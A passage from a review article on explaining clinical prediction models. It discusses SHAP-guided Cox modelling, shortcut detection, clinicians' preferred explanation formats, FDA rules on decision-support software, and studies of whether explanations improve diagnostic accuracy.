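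The rule for curves would miss an effect that rises and then levels off, because its correlation stays high.

Yan and Tsaftaris started with 59 features. Their method dropped 15, added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with four other features. The table compares the results with a plain Cox model. The C-index, which works like the AUC, is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls first.

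| | Plain Cox model | With SHAP's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 59 features: C-index | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| 59 features: parameters | 73 | 70 |
| 409 features: C-index | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| 409 features: parameters | 423 | 129 |

With 59 features, the new model puts about four more pairs of patients per thousand in the right order (95% confidence interval: one to seven). The gain is probably real, but too small for any doctor to notice. There was little left to gain because experts had already done most of the selecting. For the earlier version, the team had picked 58 features from about 400, based on published research.

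The method did more when it started from all 409 features, dropping 304 of them and adding four curves and two interactions. The plain model was poorly calibrated here, with a slope of 0.846. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, which often happens when a model has too many parameters. The recommendations raised the slope to 0.952. SHAP was most useful for weeding out features when nobody had done so by hand. But the resulting model has 129 parameters and a C-index only 0.003 higher than that of the 70-parameter model, so a clinic that wants a readable formula would probably prefer the smaller one.

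It is also unclear how much of this needed SHAP. Penalised regression, which shrinks weak coefficients, can discard features too, and Yan and colleagues call it a strong benchmark. Yan and Tsaftaris also ran a penalised model, but the gains in the table are measured against the plain one. The recommended interactions seem to depend heavily on the details of the analysis. The earlier version used a somewhat different group of patients, predicted the time to the first fall, and recommended 221 interactions instead of four.

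Still, this is a sensible way to use SHAP, because mistakes do little harm. If a recommendation is bad, the new model will predict worse for the 20% of patients the researchers set aside for testing. The doctor then gets the Cox formula and never has to interpret a SHAP contribution.

*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, using an extension of SHAP that also assigns contributions to pairs of features. In a forest trained on data from HIV patients, it found a strong interaction between CD4 immune cell count and a rating of daily functioning, which suggests adding a term for that interaction to a Cox model. In a breast cancer forest with 76 genetic features, no pair ranked among the 76 most important terms, which supports using a model without interactions.

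Researchers can also use SHAP values to group patients. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* describes a hospital model that raised an alert for 4.90% of test patients and caught 67.0% of those who later fell. Clustering the alerted patients by their SHAP values gave nine profiles, with fall rates between 12.5% and 45.0%. These clusters separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than those the researchers made from raw features.

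### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Snow or a stray header is easier to find than a fault nobody knows to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They then examined four explanation methods that use the model's slope, including Integrated Gradients but neither LIME nor SHAP.

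The heat maps highlighted the tag when an image contained it and the model relied on it. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the maps for the hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps for a model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily conclude that a model relied on the tag when it didn't. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, which has no clear outline. If the developer looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

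Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). For a classifier that used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not people had been warned about shortcuts. The heat maps thus made people who had no warning more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only a method that tests for a concept chosen by the user brought the rating down to 2, and only when people knew which shortcuts to look for.

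*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's use of a shortcut, but in a form that people often can't see. That information would help a developer who compares explanations by computer, but not one who inspects them by eye.

Later tests have had mixed results. In chest X-rays with planted markers, SHAP reliably identified the models that depended on them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, got a much worse result with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, and on half of each in another. The watermark helps a model tell dogs from cats only in the first set. But all five methods they tried, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance with either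 training set. For the SHAP version, whether the test image had a watermark explained 68% of the variation in that area's importance, while the choice of training set explained only 2%.

The SHAP version mostly responded to brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, the pictures stayed the same and the classifiers did equally well, but the watermark received less importance instead of more. These explanations scored single pixels, so LIME's patches might do better, and the result doesn't carry over directly to tables of blood tests. But it casts doubt on the usual demonstration, in which a heat map highlights a watermark and people conclude that the model relies on it.

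Explanations might also reveal an unknown shortcut indirectly, through the features that lose importance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a planted shortcut in 0% to 100% of cases, and measured importance by hiding recognisable parts of the image. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the importance of the real content fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A developer could notice this fall without knowing what the shortcut was, but would need a sound model for comparison.

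### Turning a hint into a finding

The quickest way to check a suspicion about a model is to change the input and run the model again. Adebayo and colleagues did this to check that their planted shortcuts had worked. They pasted the tag onto images that the model did not assign to the tagged class, and counted how many it then assigned to that class. They counted the model as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes altering the data as a direct way to explore a model's behaviour, and warns that standard explanation software still has trouble with complex shortcuts. However, the altered case should be one that could occur, which rules out changing a patient's creatinine without also changing the filtration estimate.

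The developer can also remove the suspicious feature, retrain the model and measure its performance again, as *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does with watermarks. This shows whether a model can perform well without the feature, but the new model may use a substitute. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers from the discussion messages, the classifier used the names of people who posted often. Unchanged performance after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the old model ignored the feature.

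The most informative check is to test the model on data where the shortcut is missing or no longer correlates with the answer. Ordinary test data are unsuitable because they often contain the same shortcut as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Clark and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same link between dogs and watermarks as in the training data. Its AUC fell to 0.86 on images without watermarks, and to 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often, since a misleading watermark hurts performance more than a missing one. These drops clearly distinguished the classifier from one that had no reason to use the watermark, whereas the heat maps had barely done so.

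This test can also reveal a problem that nobody suspected, although it doesn't identify the cause. A hospital whose X-ray model does much worse on another hospital's images could look through heat maps for possible causes, such as the metal token at the edge of the film. It could then cover the token and run the model again.

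## What do clinicians want to know when they ask why?

Doctors were asking computers for reasons long before LIME and SHAP. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by working through hundreds of if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. A doctor could type "why" and see the rule the program was applying. That rule was both a step in the program's decision procedure and a medical reason.

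Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed physicians for *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*. The physicians rated a consultation program's ability to explain its advice as the most important feature, well ahead of never making a wrong diagnosis.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed intensive care and emergency department staff for *What Clinicians Want*, at a time when models no longer consisted of rules that a doctor could read. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven a prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to be able to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, as long as they knew when to expect errors. A feature attribution addresses the first of these needs much more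 directly than the others.

### The formats clinicians prefer

Most clinicians still say they want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box around the suspicious area together with a written report.

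SHAP is popular for tables of blood tests. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule stating which two values were enough for a high-risk score. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which they could read quickly.

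Seven participants were confused by some part of the SHAP chart. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. According to Haas and colleagues, a brief explanation cleared up the confusion, and most participants then found the chart intuitive. But the interviews didn't test whether participants could explain what the length of a bar means.

Some answers suggest that participants read more into the SHAP chart than it contains. Nine responded positively when asked what it showed about the prediction's accuracy or reliability. SHAP contributions add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong, so they can help a doctor judge accuracy only indirectly, for instance if a very odd bar makes the doctor suspicious. Ten participants said the chart matched their clinical judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases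 under strain, to be the most important value, and it was. Two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand, so no participant had to interpret a strange SHAP chart.

The other formats had more obvious problems. Six participants misread the three counterfactual scenarios as measurements taken one after another. Some pointed out that a doctor can't directly change NT-proBNP, and one worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. Ten found the two-value rule too simple. One of them already knew the rule and didn't need an AI to repeat it.

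In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP with a decision tree and a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different findings depend on each other. SHAP and the tree explained a black box's predictions after the fact, while the Bayesian network was an interpretable model that made its own predictions. Five infectious disease specialists and five emergency physicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients and judged whether the explanations were understandable and helped them decide between hospital and home care.

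SHAP was the favourite overall, but the specialties differed. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of answers, compared with 44% for the emergency physicians, who chose the tree in 36%. An emergency physician who thought aloud during the survey liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. The Bayesian network came last, even though it was the only explanation that was part of the model itself. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that better design and more training might have helped. Two clinicians who rated the same case often disagreed about how good its explanations were.

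The largest of these comparisons, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. They reviewed five artificial but realistic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, they saw feature contributions from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual and a rule, and rated whether each explanation had improved their understanding of the model, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 0.74 for contributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules.

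These differences are small. When participants rated each type in general at the end, contributions still had the highest average rating for understanding the model, but the lead was no longer statistically significant. Nearly half (18) wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred a short list of the top features to a complete one.

A higher rating also shows only that clinicians felt they understood the model better. They may still be unable to tell whether a slight increase in a feature's value would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that contributions from Integrated Gradients can't reliably show this.

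### When the alternative is a written rationale

SHAP and LIME have an advantage in many of these comparisons because their competitors are tables and rules. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, also offered clinicians ordinary prose. Their model read the admission notes of intensive care patients and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The 32 participants, recruited online in the United States, were mostly nurses (78%), and only three were physicians. They compared four explanations:

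- LIME, which highlighted words in the note
- highlights based on the network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word
- the three most similar earlier patients with the predicted outcome
- a written list of the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. None rated the written reasons as hard to understand or unreasonable. Eighteen said the written reasons increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. One participant thought highlights would save time on a busy ward, while written reasons would be better when there was time to think. Others saw the written reasons as a way to communicate with doctors or patients' families.

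The explanation participants preferred had the weakest connection to the model. GPT-4 wrote the reasons from the patient's note and the outcome to discuss, without access to the calculations of the model that made the prediction. Its reasons could therefore be medically sound but unrelated to why the score was high. LIME at least ran the model on altered notes. Participants could check GPT-4's reasons against the note and their own medical knowledge, but not against the model.

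Hou and Wang had also removed obviously incorrect or irrelevant examples before the survey. Their study, like the German interviews, therefore shows which format clinicians prefer when the content looks sensible, but not whether they would notice a bad explanation. Bergomi and colleagues' participants agreed with 86% of the predictions they saw, although half of those predictions were wrong.

### What clinicians find missing

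Clinicians' requests for improvements reveal more about what they want than their rankings do. The German participants wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges. They also wanted trends, because for several blood values a steep rise matters more than any single measurement. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% means little by itself, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient at once.

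These requests are about the patient's condition. A normal range compares the patient with healthy people, and a trend compares the patient's values with last week's. SHAP compares the patient with the reference data, so a dangerously abnormal value can have a contribution close to zero if the reference patients are just as ill.

Participants in Hou and Wang's survey asked for confidence levels and for reasons based on established protocols, such as those of the American Heart Association. Explanations that showed similar patients were the least popular format for use in a real clinic, but more participants said these increased trust than said so of LIME. Clinicians already use earlier cases as evidence.

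Clinicians also want to know how to act on a system's output within their usual work. Mingels and Penders (2026) found this in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated instead on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or made a mistake.

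Doctors may also need reasons for legal protection. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study with physicians, points out that extra tests and referrals can serve as a defence against claims of negligence. A doctor who expects to defend a decision in court needs reasons that another doctor would accept, and the fact that lactate had the largest attribution is unlikely to be one.

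Clinicians don't want this much explanation for every prediction. One clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own. Six of the 14 Australian intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said their need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. In Brown and colleagues' survey, physicians considered explanations more important after working through the cases, while nurses' ratings didn't change. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

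Patients and physicians may want different explanations. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on clinical scenarios found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. The German cardiologists' objections suggest one possible reason. A patient may only want to know what would have to be different, whereas a doctor also asks whether anyone can make that change and whether it would help.

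### The parts of a rationale

Much of what clinicians ask for belongs to a rationale, the kind of reasoning a doctor might write in a patient's notes. For the intensive care patient with failing kidneys, such a note might read:

*Creatinine has risen from 1.4 to 2.1 since yesterday and urine output has fallen. Blood pressure was low for most of the night, so the kidneys probably received too little blood. Ultrasound shows no blockage. A rise in creatinine of half within a week meets the standard definition of acute kidney injury. The latest value comes from a single sample. Raise the blood pressure, stop drugs that can harm the kidneys, and repeat the test this evening.*

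The table divides this note into six parts and compares each with what a SHAP chart provides.

| Part of the rationale | In the note | In a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Findings relied on | creatinine, urine output, blood pressure | partly: the model's inputs and their contributions |
| How they bear on the diagnosis | low pressure deprived the kidneys of blood | no |
| Alternatives ruled out | no blockage on ultrasound | no |
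| Supporting evidence | the rise meets the standard definition | no |
| Uncertainty | only one sample | no |
| What to do next | treat, stop drugs, repeat the test | no |

The chart supplies only part of the first item because it can list only features that the model received. If urine output wasn't one of them, the chart can't include it, however important it is. The chart may also show a large contribution from a feature that no doctor would cite, such as the hospital ward. That information is useful for checking the model, but it doesn't belong in the patient's notes.

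The second part is causal, and this is where clinicians' expectations differ most from what the methods provide. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, argue that many of the people who use these explanations need causal information, which the methods often can't deliver. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) suggest that a feature attribution may be enough for communicating a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. They also discuss the view of the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism that could produce it. A SHAP contribution is neither, although it may point to a dependence worth investigating.

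SHAP can come a little closer to the third part if the model scores several diagnoses, such as pneumonia and heart failure. Because SHAP contributions are linear, subtracting each feature's contribution to the heart failure score from its contribution to the pneumonia score shows how much that feature contributes to the gap between the two scores. The doctor could see that fever favoured pneumonia in the model's calculation. But ruling out heart failure means finding evidence against it in the patient, such as a normal ultrasound scan of the heart, and that scan may not be among the model's inputs.

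BayesSHAP adds uncertainty ranges for the feature contributions, but these don't measure how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that an explanation for clinicians include the supporting evidence, the uncertainty, the relevant limitations and the bearing on the immediate decision. A developer could provide much of this next to the SHAP chart without changing how SHAP works, for instance by reporting how often patients with similar scores deteriorated.

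Clinicians rank SHAP highly even though it supplies little of a rationale, probably because experienced clinicians can add the missing parts themselves. A cardiologist who sees a long bar for NT-proBNP already knows what a high value means, which other conditions raise it and what to do about it, so the bar serves as a quick reminder. But the medical reasoning comes from the cardiologist, and the chart doesn't show whether the model used NT-proBNP in a way that fits that reasoning. A junior doctor may be unable to add the missing parts.

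### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think that asking for reasons is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors often use treatments that work well without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so London puts more weight on careful testing than on plausible explanations. On this view, insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate models or delay useful ones.

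Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can justifiably trust a result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence for this can come from validation studies, tests of whether the results hold up when conditions change, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a trustworthy result isn't enough to decide treatment, which also depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

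In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanation methods can help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but argue that they can't justify an individual decision. Their reason is that people have to interpret an explanation themselves, and tend to assume that the model looked at what they would have looked at. They recommend thorough validation of the model instead of explanations for each patient. CHAI also lists arguments against explanations in healthcare, including that current methods are inconsistent and hard to assess.

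Mattioli and Pelillo report two replies to London. Christian Herzog argues that accuracy alone can't support trust, which also requires justification, transparency and someone who is accountable. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards by proposing causal hypotheses that researchers can test and possibly refute. A SHAP chart doesn't do this, so their reply gives no reason to be satisfied with SHAP.

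The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. A randomised trial shows that a drug improves patients' health, even if nobody knows how, but a validation study of a risk model usually shows only that patients with higher scores become ill more often. It doesn't show that acting on the score helps them or which treatment they need. Supporters of London's view can answer that hospitals should test models in trials too, comparing care with and without the alerts. A successful trial would be a strong reason to use the alert, and a SHAP chart could not replace that evidence.

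A model's good record also applies only to the conditions in which researchers tested the model. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on the most unbalanced data did much worse on images from a hospital system outside its training data. This supports testing a model locally and repeatedly, which Durán and Jongsma would welcome. It gives much less support to explaining every prediction, since local testing would reveal the drop in performance without explanations.

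The HIV clinician describes the strongest case for an explanation, when a doctor and a reliable model disagree about a particular patient. The model's record shows how often it is right on average, but the doctor may know something that makes this patient an exception. Suppose the kidney alert goes off for someone whose creatinine has been 2.1 for years because of a stable disease. If SHAP shows that creatinine contributed by far the most to the alert, the doctor has a reason to suspect that the alert reflects the old disease rather than a new problem. The doctor can check this by entering a normal creatinine value and running the model again. SHAP helps here even though it gives no rationale, because the doctor has the missing medical knowledge.

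Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right that the chart doesn't justify a decision, but it can help a doctor find a reason to question one. Evidence that the model is reliable is probably more useful than the chart when the doctor agrees with an alert, or when the alert only prompts a bedside check the staff would do anyway.

### What American regulators expect a clinician to be able to review

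American law takes both reasons and reliability into account. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so an X-ray model is a device however good its explanations are. Other software qualifies only if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

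The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The revision could not remove the condition, because it is part of the statute. The guidance recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language account of:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
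- the medical information it needs as input
- the logic or methods behind its recommendations, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical validation
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unusual in the data

A SHAP chart could contribute to the last item and perhaps give some idea of the third. It would leave out the software's purpose, the patients it suits, the development data and the validation results. The guidance doesn't explicitly require feature contributions, so a developer could try to meet the condition with a readable scoring rule and a good description of the studies behind it.

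The 2022 version also places software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, partly because a clinician making such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that warns that a patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate is a typical example. Its developer can't avoid device regulation by adding even a very good explanation.

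## Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

Explanations can make clinicians more willing to follow a model without improving their decisions. Studies of explanations measure several outcomes, which are easiest to tell apart by looking at a single decision.

### Four outcomes of one decision

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation. A decision support tool recommends six, and the surgeon then orders five.

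Acceptance is how far the surgeon followed the advice. A common measure is the weight of advice, which divides the distance the person moved by the distance between their first answer and the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}} = \frac{5-2}{6-2} = 0.75$$

A weight of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the surgeon adopted it completely. The weight is negative if the surgeon moved away from the advice.

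Many researchers treat this number as a measure of trust, but Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, an attitude they measure with a questionnaire, from reliance, which is behaviour. A surgeon could distrust the tool and still follow it, for instance because the hospital expects it.

The weight of advice does not measure accuracy, which here means whether five units was the right order, because it is 0.75 whether the patient needs five units or two.

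Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Nicolson and colleagues call advice worth following if it is closer to the truth than the person's own first answer. Suppose a surgeon first estimates that a patient needs two units, and the tool suggests six. If the patient needs five, the tool is closer, so moving towards its answer is appropriate and staying at two is under-reliance. If the patient needs three, the surgeon's estimate is closer, so moving towards the tool's answer is over-reliance. Under this definition, a surgeon who moved from two to three in the second case would be over-relying despite reaching the right answer, because the tool's advice was further from the truth than the first estimate.

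### SHAP and a clinical explanation for blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) is one of the few studies of SHAP's effect on clinicians' decisions. The participants, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery, made decisions about short written cases before and after seeing a tool's advice. The tool gave its result alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with both a SHAP explanation and a clinical interpretation. Each form of advice had six cases, and the researchers counterbalanced the design so that practice would not favour one form.

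| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, everyone (approx.) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, senior faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Adding SHAP increased acceptance, and adding the clinical interpretation increased it again by about as much. Senior faculty gave the result alone much less weight than residents did, but the two groups gave equal weight to the result with both additions. In the surgical departments, the differences in acceptance were small enough to be due to chance. Participants also felt more confident using the system with each addition.

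The study did not test giving clinicians a clinical explanation instead of SHAP, because everyone who saw the clinical text also saw the SHAP explanation. Only a group that saw the result and the text without SHAP could show whether SHAP added anything to the text.

The format of an explanation may matter more than the attribution method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, using both charts and text. Members of the public and medical students found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 shown as text and SHAP shown as a chart. They concluded that people were mostly responding to the text.

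The transfusion study also does not show whether the clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. Its outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and its abstract mentions no vignettes with wrong advice. A higher weight of advice probably meant better orders if all the advice was good, but if some of it was bad, the most persuasive version may have done the most harm in those cases. Weight of advice alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so the study does not show that SHAP or the clinical text helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

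### Do explanations add anything to a prediction?

To find out whether an explanation improves accuracy, a study has to compare it with the same prediction shown alone. Nicolson and colleagues did this with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in Britain, who estimated fetal age from an ultrasound image of the head. Clinicians normally measure the head and look up the result in a growth chart, but the participants had to judge by eye, which none had trained to do.

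The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The model estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of an image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanations showed these earlier images with heat maps, so that participants could see, for example, that an estimate of about 30 weeks was based on a region's similarity to one in an earlier image. Unlike LIME and SHAP, these explanations show comparisons that the model makes when calculating its estimate.

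| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate reduced the error by about a third. Of the further changes in the last column, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. Because the explanations always came last, practice could also account for some of the remaining improvement. But a study with ten participants could easily miss a modest benefit.

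Results varied widely between participants. With explanations, one person's error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Six people improved and four got worse. Those who said the explanations had helped them had generally improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The participant whose error rose most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Another, who did slightly worse, wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was "as much explanation as I need".

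Explanations did not significantly change trust either, though average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match how participants estimated age themselves. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also found that adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the model produced its recommendation.

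### What happens when the advice is wrong

Explanations could still be worthwhile if they helped clinicians notice a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using explanations that marked areas of an image. According to The Hospitalist, hospital clinicians in 13 American states reviewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

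Jabbour and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than with no AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the drop.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays: marking the relevant area of the image and showing a similar earlier case. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed more accurately with marked areas than with similar cases. But they also accepted or rejected the advice faster, whether or not it was right.

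*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which compared four forms of help with diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

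In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI got two of them wrong. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
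| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a form of help improved accuracy when the AI was right, the more it reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more likely to follow the AI. The forms did not differ statistically significantly in overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, the written explanation reduced accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did.

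The written explanations could sound convincing for either diagnosis because GPT-4V was explaining a prediction that another model had already made. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the text included the fact that one half did not match the other, a real warning sign of melanoma. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary by MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, people without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

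### Are doctors harder to mislead?

The task was much harder in the second experiment, where 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition in each photograph without a list of options or any information about the patient. Without AI help, their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The bare prediction produced the largest gain (25.8 points) and the written explanation the smallest (17.7), though this difference could be due to chance.

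Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing the predictions, so their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, compared with about 70 points for the people judging moles.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", which they define as being right only on images where the AI was also right. But this measure depends partly on skill. Someone with an 11.5% chance of identifying each condition without help would miss both of two images about 78% of the time. If those were the two images the AI got wrong, that person would count as deferential even if the AI had no influence on their answers. The comparison supports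 the idea that expertise protects people, but it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from recognising bad advice.

The written explanations gave the physicians a better idea of when they might be wrong. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

In half of the groups, participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer. Final accuracy was about the same as in the groups that answered first, but among physicians who saw written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

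### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations did better in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 published teaching cases. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave one group no help. The other three groups saw different kinds of output from the language model GPT-4:

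- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors in the model's diagnoses.

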